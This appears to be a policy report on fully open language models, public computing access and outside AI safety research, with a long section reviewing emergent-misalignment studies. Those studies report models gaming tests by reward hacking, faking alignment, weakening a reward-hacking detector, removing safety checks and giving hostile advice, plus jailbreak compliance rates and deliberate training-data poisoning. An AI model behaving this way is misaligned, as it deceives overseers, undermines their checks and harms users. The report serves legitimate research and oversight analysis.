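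The largest K2 Horizon model also took less than half as much compute to train as Apertus 70B, though it is far more capable. Even before post-training, it solved 95 percent of the school mathematics problems in the GSM8K test, while the finished Apertus solved 78 percent. The two teams ran the test differently, but their settings are unlikely to explain the gap. IFM had an extra year of published research to draw on, and the synthetic text passed on some of the ability of the models that wrote it. The table doesn't count the compute used to train those models. A law that ranked models by training compute would treat Apertus as the riskier model.

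### Whether the performance claims hold up

The K2 Horizon models are far below the frontier in scale, since Grok 4 took roughly 200 times as much compute as the largest of them. MBZUAI (2026) nevertheless announced them as "frontier-grade", and *K2-Horizon* calls them a frontier fleet in its title. IFM more carefully claims that each model competes with the best open-weight models of its size.

IFM's *K2-Horizon-375B-A23B-FP8* compares the largest K2 Horizon model with four open-weight rivals on 18 tests. K2 Horizon came first on two, one on using software tools and one on answering questions about large codebases, and second on eight. GLM 5.2, which has twice as many parameters, beat it on 14 of the 17 tests for which both have scores, often narrowly. The gap was wide in hard science. On CritPt, a test of physics problems modeled on unsolved ones, K2 Horizon scored 8.6 percent and GLM 5.2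 scored 20.9 percent.

So the claim is fair for work such as handling files and running software, but weaker for science. It also depends on scores that IFM measured itself for its own model. For rival models, IFM used scores from Artificial Analysis, an independent testing firm, where it could. Cornelißen found no outside measurements of IFM's model the day after its release. No outside group is known to have repeated one of the training runs, as Google did with the smaller Olmo 3 model. IFM has published its testing software, which makes it easy for others to check the scores.

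A university could verify the finished models' scores on a single server with eight chips, but verifying the training recipe would require retraining them. At Olmo 3's price per operation, retraining would cost about $6 million for the largest model and about $2.5 million for the 7-billion-parameter one.

### Who can question each developer

Both projects depend on governments that want a model of their own, so neither has a neutral backer. Supporters of Apertus talk of digital sovereignty. MBZUAI said that K2 Horizon confirmed the UAE's lead in building AI "developed by national institutions", and The National's *UAE's AI university introduces world's largest 'fully open' models* (2026) presents the release as part of the country's effort to make its economy less dependent on oil and gas. The university is also training 80,000 federal employees to use AI. Its launch statement for K2 Horizon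 doesn't give a budget.

The difference is that people in Switzerland can object safely. Parliament votes on the budgets of the federal universities, journalists can request documents under a freedom-of-information law, and a taxpayer who thinks Apertus is a waste can say so in a newspaper without fear. Lavrovsky told Swissinfo, which belongs to the public broadcaster, that the project's large share of public computing time "is not without debate". Swissinfo also reported users' complaints and Liip's reasons for not using the model.

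In the UAE, citizens can't vote the government out, and insulting its rulers is a crime. The National's article on K2 Horizon quotes the university's president and an IFM director, but no outside sources. This is common in launch-day stories, and a local article from a year later would allow a fairer comparison. Still, a journalist in Abu Dhabi would face a personal risk in writing a critical article that a journalist in Bern would not.

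The two developers published most of their material by choice. Hernández-Cano and colleagues designed their filters to meet the data rules of the EU's AI Act, but those rules don't require anyone to release hundreds of checkpoints. IFM's licence governs what people may do with the files but doesn't require IFM to supply them, so when the training data was overdue in September, outsiders could only point out the delay and wait.

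*K2-Horizon* describes four sets of safety test questions about the UAE, which IFM reports separately from its main results. One contains hostile requests about government bodies, members of the royal family, charities and critical infrastructure, and the model scores higher the more of them it refuses. Another contains leading questions, for which the best answer is a balanced discussion. The other two test factual accuracy, and one of them draws on a private database about the country's leadership.

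There are innocent reasons for such tests. A model should refuse to help someone threaten an official in any country, and the set of leading questions rewards the model for engaging with controversy. But distinguishing an attack on a ruler from a legitimate question about him takes political judgment, and here the people who made that judgment live under the ruler's laws. Checking it would require the test questions and the post-training examples, but IFM has not published the examples, and the database is proprietary.

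An outside researcher could still put the same questions about the royal family to checkpoints from before and after post-training, to find out whether the answers changed and at which stage. That wouldn't identify the training examples responsible, but it is much more than anyone can do with a closed model.

### Whether openness can stand in for democratic oversight

Cornelißen's article is the best argument that it can. Within a day of the launch, someone with no connection to the UAE and no special access had found that the release fell short of its description. No parliament was involved, and no official in Abu Dhabi could have prevented it. Members of parliament seldom understand training data well enough to ask about it, and a Swiss committee that summoned the Apertus team would probably learn less than a doctoral student with the files. The first Apertus models would also remain open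 to inspection if a later Swiss parliament cut the project's funding.

But the builder decides what to publish. IFM released enough for people to study how its largest model learned, but withheld the data most relevant to how the model treats its funders. It may have had ordinary reasons, such as licences or size. Outsiders can't compel IFM to explain, though a court or parliament can sometimes compel a laboratory under its authority to do so.

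Inspection also comes too late to stop a release, and the files don't record some decisions. Whether Alps should be used for a language model or for climate research, for example, depends on what the public wants, which the training logs don't show.

Openness can therefore let outsiders do the fact-finding part of oversight, often better than officials would, but it doesn't give anyone the power to order changes. Swiss institutions have that power, though they work slowly and through budgets, and it isn't clear that any of them would have examined Apertus before its release. The UAE's government has more direct power over its laboratory, but the public has little say in how the government uses that power. Apertus is therefore accountable to the public, with some weak spots, while K2 Horizon is state-backed and open to foreign inspection but less accountable to the public.

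### What safety research has come of them

Most reported uses of Apertus are practical, such as translation, journalism and medicine. Its main contribution to safety so far is the team's own study of memorisation. The developers also added a small amount of deliberately harmful text, known as poison, during the first 9 trillion tokens of training, and published that text. Other researchers can use it to study whether someone could influence a large model by planting such text on the web. The team describes the setup in its report and leaves the results to later work.

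Apertus is not especially safe. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the larger version complied with 10.3 percent of direct requests and 36.2 percent of those that used tricks people had devised to get around refusals. Olmo 2 32B complied with 9.7 and 25.1 percent, and Llama 3.3 70B with 24.7 and 41.6 percent. Hernández-Cano and colleagues say they did not try to make Apertus resist such tricks, because fine-tuning could undo the protection. They leave it to whoever deploys the model to add filters, which is a demanding task for a cantonal office or a small newspaper.

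IFM ran a broader set of tests, with 88 chat tasks and 16,458 answers from each model. The largest K2 Horizon model and its predecessor, K2-V2, had the same average score of 0.901, but the average hides two opposite changes. The score fell from 0.967 to 0.918 on tricks meant to get around refusals, and rose from 0.637 to 0.800 on harmless requests that sound dangerous, which a model ought to answer. IFM warns that the results are probably optimistic, because the prompts were fixed in advance and a real attacker would adapt to the model's answers. IFM also used a closed OpenAI model to grade the answers, so outsiders won't be able to repeat the grading exactly if OpenAI withdraws that model.

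More surprisingly, the logs show that partway through the training of the 3.7-billion-parameter model, its scores fell by about 28 points on a hard version of MMLU and about 15 on school mathematics. Both had recovered by the next checkpoint that IFM tested. The training loss, a running measure of prediction errors that engineers watch for signs of trouble, showed nothing unusual. If a safety score can drop in the same way, evaluating a single checkpoint could give a badly misleading result, and a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't know.

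These findings all come from the developers. Outside researchers have not yet produced a body of safety research on either family like the one on Pythia. K2 Horizon is well suited to such research, but it is only a few months old. IFM trained four of the models on the same 22 trillion tokens. The 7-billion and 32-billion-parameter models received identical text at every step, as did the 3.7-billion and 36-billion ones. Researchers could now check whether memorisation is spread as evenly over training as it was in Pythia, without training anything themselves. They could do so on a model almost three times as large as the largest Pythia and trained on over 70 times as much text.

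## Emergent misalignment: a safety finding by outside researchers

Researchers can also study AI safety with models that other people built. In February 2025, a group led by Truthful AI, a nonprofit in Berkeley, reported that training a language model to write insecure computer code also made it hostile in conversations unrelated to code. They called this emergent misalignment. A model is misaligned when it behaves in ways its developers didn't intend, for example by trying to harm its users. OpenAI and Anthropic investigated the finding in their own models, and university researchers have since challenged parts of the explanation.

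### The first experiment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) published *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* in Nature. They fine-tuned GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, on 6,000 programming requests they had adapted from a dataset by Anthropic researchers. Every answer in the training set was code with a security flaw, such as a program that copies a file and then lets anyone on the computer alter the copy. Neither the requests nor the answers mentioned security.

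The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80 percent of the time, as expected. The team then asked it eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and had an ordinary copy of GPT-4o judge the answers. The fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers 20 percent of the time, while the original never did. The fine-tuned model told a bored user to look for expired medicines that might make them woozy, and suggested hiring a hitman to a user who had had enough of their husband.

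Betley and colleagues trained three other kinds of model for comparison:

- One learned from secure code.
- One learned from the same insecure code, but in each request the user asked for the flaw, for instance to teach a class.
- One learned to comply with harmful requests.

None of them became hostile in a similar way. The second comparison is the most informative, because the code was identical and only the request differed. Betley and colleagues suggest that the effect depends on the intent the training examples imply. An assistant appears malicious when it secretly gives a user flawed code, but not when the user asked for that code as a teaching example. The third comparison makes it unlikely that the model had simply lost its safety training, because the model trained on insecure code usually still refused harmful requests.

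The rate reached about 50 percent in GPT-4.1, a newer OpenAI model, and was close to zero in some weaker models. In Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba, it stayed at roughly 8 percent or less. These rates don't predict how often a model would misbehave in ordinary use, because the team picked the questions.

Some of the experiments still required the open-weight model. Betley and colleagues tested Qwen every 10 steps during fine-tuning and found that it began learning to write insecure code before its other answers got worse. Harmful answers became noticeably more common after about 40 steps. But the two changes overlapped too much for a developer to prevent the problem by stopping training early.

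The researchers also fine-tuned the base version of Qwen, which had never been trained to be a safe assistant. It answered every question in code, so they asked the questions inside a programming task. It gave harmful answers more often than the finished assistant did, although insecure code and hostile answers were hard to tell apart in this format. The assistant training that companies add after pretraining therefore can't be the only cause.

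### Reproducing the effect in small models

In June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues published *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*. Biologists use model organisms such as fruit flies because these are easier to study than people, and the team wanted an equivalent for misalignment. They fine-tuned open-weight Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, replacing the insecure code with bad medical advice, risky financial advice or dangerous recommendations for extreme sports.

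The effect appeared even in the smallest models. A model with 14 billion parameters gave misaligned answers 40 percent of the time, while 99 percent of its answers were coherent. Coherence matters because a model that produces nonsense may look hostile by accident.

The team could also cause the effect with a very small change called a rank-1 adapter. Much of a language model consists of large tables of numbers, or matrices. A rank-1 adapter leaves a matrix W as it is and adds the product of two lists of numbers, a and b:

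new W = W + b × aᵀ

If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million numbers, while the adapter has only 10,000. One adapter on one matrix was enough to produce emergent misalignment, so groups with little computing power could study it. Many of the later papers use this team's datasets.

It's still surprising that training a model on bad medical advice can make it misaligned on unrelated subjects too. Soligo, Turner and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment is Easy, Narrow Misalignment is Hard*, note that experts failed to predict this effect, called emergent misalignment, in a pre-registered survey. Their experiments showed that a model can learn to give bad advice on only one subject, but that general misalignment is a more stable and efficient way to fit the training examples.

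### What OpenAI found inside GPT-4o

OpenAI published its own investigation on 18 June 2025 and presented it as building on "existing research". *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025) showed that the problem extended beyond code. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o on eight sets of 6,000 wrong answers, each from a different area, such as health, law or car maintenance. Every set caused broad misalignment, and subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

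They then ran experiments that an outside group couldn't have run. They repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o with no safety training and found similar rates of misalignment. They also used reinforcement learning to reward o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, for wrong answers. It became misaligned too, and sometimes wrote that it was playing a "bad boy" character.

To look for the cause, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. As a language model processes text, each token produces a long list of numbers called activations. The autoencoder learns to rebuild each list by adding together a few patterns from a very large collection. Researchers call these patterns features, and many of them correspond to something recognisable, such as sarcasm. OpenAI trained its autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations for part of the model's pretraining text, and it learned 2.1 million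 features. The team used them as follows:

1. They gave 44 test questions to GPT-4o before and after fine-tuning and measured how much the activity of each feature changed.
2. They selected the 1,000 features that had increased most.
3. They added each feature to the original model's activations to see whether it became misaligned, and subtracted the most powerful ones from the fine-tuned models to see whether they recovered.

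Ten features had strong effects in both directions. Wang and colleagues called the strongest one the "toxic persona". In ordinary text it was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, and adding it made GPT-4o answer like a comic villain. The researchers suggest that the model learned to imitate many kinds of character during pretraining, and that training it on bad advice strengthens the characters who would give such advice, along with their other habits.

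This also gave OpenAI a possible early warning. The toxic persona became noticeably more active when only 5 percent of the fine-tuning examples were bad, even though the behavioural test showed no misalignment at that level. Misalignment showed up in the test once 25 percent of the health examples or 75 percent of the code examples were bad. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. Further training on fewer than 200 examples of secure code reduced the rate of misaligned answers to 0.1 percent.

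But the finding may matter less for ordinary training data. When Wang and colleagues trained GPT-4o on mistakes made by real people, such as wrong solutions to math problems, fewer than 1 percent of its answers were misaligned as long as the model remained coherent. Language models wrote most of the training sets that produced strong effects.

OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* later reported that fine-tuning also weakens some features, and that strengthening them again can realign the model. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), at the University of Bonn, found a similar combination of strengthened and weakened features in four open-weight models. Their paper, *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, reports that strengthening a single feature could make a well-behaved model give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time.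 University researchers can now do such research without access to a company's model.

The Bonn group also searched a million web documents from an open pretraining dataset for text that activated these features, and found many stories about villains and domination. This shows what kind of text the features respond to, but not that such stories created them. To test whether they did, researchers would have to train one model with the stories and one without, as EleutherAI and its partners did with biology for Deep Ignorance.

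### Reward hacking at Anthropic

A company is unlikely to train a model on insecure code deliberately, but it might accidentally teach one to cheat. During reinforcement learning, the model may find a way to get the reward without doing the task, for instance by altering the tests that check its code. Researchers call this reward hacking.

Wang and colleagues examined a model from the o3-mini family that had learned to cheat on about 80 percent of programming tasks. It scored zero on their main test of misalignment. However, compared with a model that hadn't learned to cheat, it was more likely to remove safety checks and to claim results from tools it couldn't use.

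In November 2025, Anthropic reported a much stronger effect in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks Anthropic had used for its real products. Once the model had learned to cheat, it also pretended to be aligned and cooperated with malicious users. When the researchers asked it to help write a tool for detecting reward hacking, it tried to weaken the tool 12 percent of the time.

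Three remedies worked: preventing the cheating, making safety training more varied, and telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. Anthropic calls the last of these inoculation prompting. It resembles the comparison in which users asked for insecure code, because cheating with permission doesn't imply that the model is malicious.

The UK AI Security Institute tried to reproduce this with models that anyone can download. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) trained two sizes each of Olmo 3 and OpenAI's gpt-oss on problems from programming competitions. The models reliably learned to cheat, but only sometimes became broadly misaligned. The average rate of misalignment was highest when the prompt asked the model to cheat, the opposite of what Anthropic had found. Discussing the post, Golechha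 and colleagues accepted that the rates were too low and the error bars too wide to conclude much about this.

It's hard to know why the results differ, because the two teams used different models and different tasks. Anthropic could rerun the institute's experiments, since the institute published its code, data and checkpoints, but the institute can't rerun Anthropic's, which used a private model and private training tasks. For now, the best evidence that reward hacking in real products causes serious misalignment comes from Anthropic's study of its own model.

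### Challenges from university researchers

Much of the criticism concerns measurement. In a position paper titled *Anthropomorphic Misalignment Research Needs Stronger Evidence*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) at ETH Zurich scored the same set of answers in several reasonable ways, varying the judging model, the cut-off for calling an answer misaligned and the way of combining scores. The misalignment rate ranged from 3.7 to 12.9 percent.

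The Zurich team also fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on strange but harmless data. Misaligned replies made up 5.9 percent of its coherent answers after training on unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and 4.5 percent after training on toilet humour. A rate of a few percent in a small model may therefore show only that unusual training data has disrupted the model. This weakens the original result for Qwen more than the one for GPT-4o, which was 20 percent and had good comparisons.

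Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) questioned whether misalignment is so easy to reverse. For *An Emergent Mirage*, they trained a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters on risky financial advice, then on safe advice, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples seemed to realign the model, and it stayed aligned through the second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the team made the lengths similar, the quick recovery largely disappeared and the model could become misaligned again. A sudden internal change that Turner's team had linked to the start of misalignment also appeared in the first round of training but not in later ones. OpenAI used different data and a different model, so these results don't refute the rapid realignment it reported, but they are a good reason to check the length of the answers there too.

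Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), at the University of Chicago, offer a rival explanation in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*. They argue that fine-tuning teaches the model harmful behaviour rather than giving it an evil character, and that this behaviour spreads to whatever the model already represents as similar to the training examples. To test this, they fine-tuned six open-weight models, including Olmo 3.1, in 12 combinations of model and training set.

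In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that a model's activations before fine-tuning could be used to predict its behaviour afterwards. For each of 822 prompts, they measured how far the original model's activations were from the average for the training examples. The closer a prompt was to the training data, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be. The average correlation between distance and harmfulness was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship.

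Li and colleagues found other evidence that the training data matters more than a general tendency to be evil. Rewriting advice as code, or code as advice, roughly halved the misalignment rate, though the content stayed the same. They also identified the internal pattern linked to misalignment in an Olmo model they had trained on insecure code, and removed that pattern from another Olmo model trained on bad medical advice. If both models had become misaligned in the same way, this should have lowered the second model's misalignment rate, but the rate rose from 4.5 to 15.3 percent.

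The correlation is probably weaker than it looks, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores over groups of up to 20 prompts and reported the part of each model where the relationship was clearest. They also claim that telling a model to be evil doesn't produce the same pattern. That is true on average across four models, but in Olmo 3.1 the correlation was −0.66 with an evil instruction and −0.65 after fine-tuning, so in that model the test doesn't distinguish an evil character from the explanation Li and colleagues propose.

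The two explanations may also account for different things. Distance from the training data helps predict which questions will get harmful answers, but it doesn't explain why a model trained on flawed code would recommend a hitman instead of just giving careless advice. The idea of a learned character explains that better. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) measures eight kinds of behaviour and finds that two models with similar overall rates of misalignment may misbehave in quite different ways.

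These challenges leave the basic finding intact. Both Rao's and Li's teams reproduced emergent misalignment before disputing how to explain it. It remains uncertain how often it would arise in normal training, how easily developers could reverse it, and whether it has a single cause.

### Which steps needed which models

The table shows what kind of access each step required.

| Step | Who did it | What they needed |
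|---|---|---|
| Discover the effect in GPT-4o | Betley and colleagues | OpenAI's fine-tuning service |
| Test a model without assistant training | Betley and colleagues | An open-weight base model |
| Reproduce the effect in small models | Turner, Soligo and colleagues | Open-weight models |
| Find the features in GPT-4o | Wang and colleagues | GPT-4o's activations and pretraining text |
| Study reward hacking in product training | MacDiarmid and colleagues | Anthropic's model and training tasks |
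| Try to reproduce the reward-hacking result | Golechha and colleagues | Open-weight and fully open models |
| Find out which text creates the features | Open question | Models trained from scratch |

None of the completed steps required a publicly accountable laboratory to build its own model, which counts against the claim that academics must build models to do important safety research. Researchers might have missed the effect if they had used a weaker model, since it was much clearer in GPT-4o than in Qwen. Small models became useful once researchers knew what to look for and had better training data.

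The discovery depended on OpenAI, which sold fine-tuning to outsiders and gave Betley and colleagues free computing credits. Open Philanthropy, a large charitable funder, paid for some of the work. The team included people from universities in Warsaw, London, Toronto and California, and one from the UK AI Security Institute. The line between outsiders and companies is not always clear, since Neel Nanda, who co-wrote *Model Organisms*, worked at Google DeepMind.

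OpenAI had better access to GPT-4o than anyone and could have made the discovery first. It may have had no reason to ask a model trained on bad code about topics unrelated to code, such as marriage, or its staff may have seen something similar without publishing it. OpenAI produced a detailed internal study within four months of the outside researchers' publication. University groups then did much of the checking, which required only open-weight models.

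We included this example because it was a prominent success, so it doesn't show how often outside researchers make such discoveries or how many projects fail for lack of access. Counts of published papers give a broader but crude picture.

*Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) counted papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025 at selected universities and companies. It divided credit for each paper among its authors' institutions.

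| | Universities | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Papers on safety and reliability | 438 | 255 |
| All papers on generative AI | 3,140 | 1,272 |
| Safety and reliability as a share | 14% | 20% |

The universities published more safety papers, but the companies devoted a larger share of their papers to safety. The companies focused on model testing and alignment, and published little about what happens after a product's release. The comparison has no separate category for nonprofits such as Truthful AI or for government institutes, so it leaves out much of the work that led to and followed the discovery.

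Counts like this probably also understate what companies do. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), which counted only company papers, notes that its method leaves out unpublished research and anything companies share in forms other than papers. It counts a paper as a company's if the company published it on its website or employed the first author, so it can miss work led by an outsider with company coauthors. Neither count records whether the researchers needed a company's model, an open-weight model or their own model, so we can't tell whether the work on emergent misalignment was typical.

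## Public computing and company access: what outside researchers depend on

The researchers who discovered emergent misalignment relied on OpenAI's fine-tuning service and free credits from the company. Most outside researchers similarly depend on a government for computing power or a company for access to a model. The provider decides how much they get and on what terms, which limits the questions they can answer.

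### How US researchers get public computing

The National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) gives researchers and teachers in the United States free computing power, models and data. The National Science Foundation (NSF) launched it as a pilot in January 2024, and NSF says the pilot has since supported over 800 research projects. Federal agencies pay for some of the computers, and more than 25 companies and nonprofits contribute hardware, software or credits.

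In a guide for applicants, Dahan, Michael and colleagues (2026), in *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources*, describe the process:

1. The researcher submits a proposal of up to three pages that explains the project and calculates how much computing it needs.
2. At least two reviewers assess it, in rounds that take place about once a month.
3. A committee matches each successful proposal with particular computers or services, and may change the amount.
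4. The researcher hears the result within three months of applying and waits another one to three weeks for access.

The project must involve AI, and everyone on it must work through an eligible organisation based in the United States. They must use the resources within 12 months and make their results openly available. Microsoft, which contributes cloud computing, lists start-ups and small businesses with federal grants among those who can apply.

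Applicants who have done similar work before have an advantage in the review. Dahan and colleagues warn that proposals often fail to show that the team is ready for the scale it proposes, and this is hard to show for a group that has never had access to a large computer. A newer kind of award for start-up projects partly solves this problem. Reviewers decide within two weeks, and successful groups can then test their programs on one system for up to three months.

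Safety researchers may also worry that Anthropic and OpenAI could learn of plans to look for faults in their models, because both companies, like every provider, have a representative on the committee that matches projects with resources. Applicants can hide a proposal from the companies only if they request nothing but government-funded resources.

The companies can also pull back. In January 2026, Dahan and colleagues listed the cloud services of Nvidia, Amazon and Google as "on pause".

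### What an award can train

NSF's *U.S. NAIRR pilot brings cutting-edge AI resources to researchers and educators* reports that David Baker, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, was awarded 5,000 hours on the Lonestar system in Texas. Computing centres usually count in GPU-hours, which NAIRR Pilot's *Frequently Asked Questions* defines as running time multiplied by the number of chips. If Baker's hours were GPU-hours, he could have used all 48 of Lonestar's Nvidia A100 chips for just over four days.

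An A100 can perform at most 312 trillion operations per second, and a well-run training job might achieve 40 percent of that. On those assumptions, 5,000 GPU-hours provide:

5,000 × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × (312 × 10¹²) ≈ 2.2 × 10²¹ FLOP

By the rule of thumb for training compute, this would train three 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens each. The table compares it with real training runs and with the computing available to the whole pilot in its early days, as estimated in *The NAIRR Pilot* by CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University.

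| Computing | FLOP | Multiple of the award |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 GPU-hours on A100 chips | 2.2 × 10²¹ | 1 |
| One Deep Ignorance model | 3.1 × 10²² | 14 |
| Olmo 3 32B (pretraining) | 1.1 × 10²⁴ | 500 |
| The whole NAIRR pilot, early estimate | 3.2 × 10²⁴ | about 1,500 |
| Apertus 70B | 6.3 × 10²⁴ | about 2,900 |
| Grok 4 | about 5 × 10²⁶ | about 230,000 |

Baker's award may not be typical, but the average award is probably about the same size. CSET put the pilot's total at about 3.3 million hours, some counted per chip and some per whole machine. If 800 projects had shared those hours equally, each would have received about 4,100. This is a rough check, because awards vary in size and the pilot has added newer hardware since then.

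An award like this is enough for useful safety research. A group could train two small models that differ only in their training text, or fine-tune existing open-weight models many times. Doctoral students at the University of Utah, for example, are using NAIRR to test whether language models remain reliable and trustworthy after being compressed to reduce running costs.

But the award would not cover training one Deep Ignorance model, and the project needed several. Combining awards would help only up to a point, because a large training run also needs many chips at the same time. Training Olmo 3 Think 32B, for example, took 1,024 Nvidia H100s at once. In January 2026, the five federally supported systems with this generation of chip had 1,360 in total. The largest had 608, and many other projects needed those chips too.

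Company donations help only a little. Voltage Park, which rents out computing power, is contributing one million H100-hours to the pilot, according to its *5 Ways the NAIRR Pilot is Expanding Access to AI Research Resources* (2025). This is less than the roughly 1.4 million H100-hours Ai2 used for that one Olmo model.

### A new centre for a programme without permanent status

On 1 September 2026, NSF announced an operations centre to turn the pilot into a lasting service. The San Diego Supercomputer Center will run the centre with the Texas Advanced Computing Center. They will coordinate the providers, build a single website for finding and requesting resources, and train and support users. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) reports that NSF is paying $35 million over five years and that the pilot reached about 900 research teams and educators in its first two and a half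 years.

The centre should make NAIRR easier to use, but the award mainly pays for staff and services, and $7 million a year wouldn't buy many chips anyway. NSF and Nvidia committed more than four times as much to OMAI, the project behind Olmo, over the same number of years.

NAIRR also has no permanent legal status. MeriTalk reports that a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill in 2026 that would formally establish it. Until Congress passes such a law, NAIRR depends on NSF's priorities and on what companies choose to give. This uncertainty matters most for multiyear projects. A doctoral student can finish a study within a 12-month award, but a team planning a family of models like Pythia can't count on having computing the next year.

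### Genesis-Science-1: a public programme that a company leads

In July 2026, the US Department of Energy and the company Arcee AI (2026) announced Genesis-Science-1, an open-weight model for scientific computing. The model is part of the Genesis Mission, which the White House launched in November 2025 to speed up science with AI. It should be able to handle tasks such as modernising old research software or managing a series of simulations, and keep a record that other scientists can check.

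Arcee leads the development and will secure the computing power, choose the training data, train the model and release it. Scientists at the department's national laboratories will supply research material, define tasks, design tests and judge the results. It is odd that Arcee has to find the computing power, since the department owns some of the world's largest supercomputers. The announcement doesn't explain this or say what the government will pay.

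NAIRR lends researchers computers to answer questions they choose. For Genesis-Science-1, universities and other organisations instead offer their data and expertise to a model that Arcee is building. The first application deadline was two weeks after the announcement, and successful applicants had another two weeks to deliver their contributions. In return, they get early access for testing and a credit in the technical report.

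The laboratories have some influence. They review their material before it leaves the department, and their scientists decide whether the model's work is sound. People must also approve any decision that involves safety or publication. A laboratory that has the weights can keep one version of the model for years and run it on its own machines, which is important for repeating an experiment.

But Arcee has promised only the weights, a technical report and some examples of the tasks, not the full training data or intermediate checkpoints, so researchers will be able to study the finished model but not how it learned. Public money or public data doesn't make a model fully open unless the government asks for that at the start. The government can set such conditions, as NAIRR does by requiring users to publish their results.

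### What each kind of company access allows

Researchers who use public computers still need a frontier company's permission to use its model. What they can find out depends on how much access the company gives them.

A researcher can use an ordinary chat window or API to test how a model behaves, for example by asking it thousands of questions, giving it long tasks, or comparing it with a rival model. These tests can show that a model has a fault, but they rarely show why.

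A company's fine-tuning service lets a researcher change a model's training and observe what happens, as Betley and colleagues did with GPT-4o. But the company keeps the weights, so the researcher can't look inside the altered model. The company can also reject a dataset or stop offering the service.

An AI company's internal records can explain events that outsiders would never see. They include logs of what a model did during training and testing, the reasoning it wrote before acting, and earlier versions that the company never released. Companies rarely share these records. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that a company that does usually negotiates a separate contract, whose terms are seldom public, and can strongly influence when the research takes place, what it covers and what the researchers publish.

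### Free access for academics

Companies have recently expanded the most basic kind of access. On 29 July 2026, OpenAI announced ChatGPT for Academic Researchers, which offers free use of its models. The programme was to start with 10,000 participants that summer, according to *OpenAI will provide free AI models to select researchers* (Campbell, 2026). R&D World reports that participants also get training and hands-on support, and that the programme is part of a $250 million plan to support outside research through 2027. OpenAI already had a separate programme that gives researchers API credits. A month after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic announced 10,000 free or discounted places for scientific research groups.

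These programmes are mainly for scientists who want to use AI in their own fields, such as genetics or astrophysics. They may produce a lot of good science, but free access to ChatGPT doesn't let a safety researcher see anything that a paying customer can't. API credits are more useful for safety research because they let a researcher use a script to run the same test thousands of times.

Researchers may also win access and be unable to use it. For Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, a chemist at Yeshiva University examined the public terms of ten programmes, including NAIRR and several run by OpenAI and Anthropic. She had expected to find hidden requirements for applicants but found only three across all ten. Nine of the programmes stated who could apply. The gaps concerned what happened next:

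- Six didn't say how long the access would last.
- Seven reported nothing about whether people used it or what came of it.
- Between five and seven didn't say who was responsible if something went wrong.
- For eight or nine, it was unclear whether a researcher could start work without further approval from their university.

The figures are ranges because Lavinda had AI models read the documents twice, separately, and the two readings sometimes disagreed. The result for the last question is weak because the readings agreed on only five of the ten programmes. That result also counts unclear wording as a possible barrier, which doesn't show that any researcher was turned away.

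Lavinda had won a 25-person workspace from one of the programmes. She reports that a US university, which she doesn't name, required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring any AI product, even a free one. She asked whether supervised students could use the workspace with public data. She received a ticket number but had no answer 18 days later, and she was still waiting when she published the paper.

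One slow reply shows why a company's count of places awarded is a poor measure of research, though it doesn't show that the problem is common, and 18 days isn't long for university administration. Lavinda proposes that programmes also report how many recipients start using their access, how long this takes, and how many are still using it after 90 days. A university with lawyers and security staff who already know the product will probably approve it sooner, so equal awards may help rich universities more.

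### Protection for researchers who test in good faith

Safety researchers often have to do things that a company's terms of use forbid, such as trying to get around a model's refusals to test how reliable they are. The company may not be able to tell such a researcher from a criminal, and it can close the researcher's account or threaten to sue.

In 2024, Shayne Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI companies offer a safe harbour to people who test models in good faith. Companies would agree not to sue researchers or close their accounts if they follow reasonable rules for reporting what they find. Independent bodies could help decide who qualifies, so that a company couldn't shut out its critics.

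The idea has since entered the wider debate about auditing. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a paper with authors from universities, nonprofits and think tanks, recommends that governments and companies create "targeted" safe harbours. The rules would protect auditors only if they followed established good practice, and would have to ensure that someone is liable for any harm.

These conditions address the difficulty of deciding whom to protect. If calling oneself a researcher were enough, people who wanted to misuse a model would do so. Protecting only well-known institutions would exclude many of the independent testers who most need it, since a university can often defend its own staff. It seems fairer to judge people by their conduct than by their employer. For example, a company could ask whether they reported the fault promptly and took no more data than they needed. But a company can only judge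 this after the test, so the researcher still takes some risk.

A safe harbour also wouldn't give researchers new access. It would protect someone who finds a way around a model's refusals, but it wouldn't let them see the training data that might explain the failure.

### Testing AI researchers through ordinary access

Ordinary access can still answer important questions. Some forecasts of very rapid AI progress assume that AI systems will soon do AI research on their own, and companies have made bold claims about this. In July 2026, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues tested whether AI agents can do this in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, with models that anyone can pay to use.

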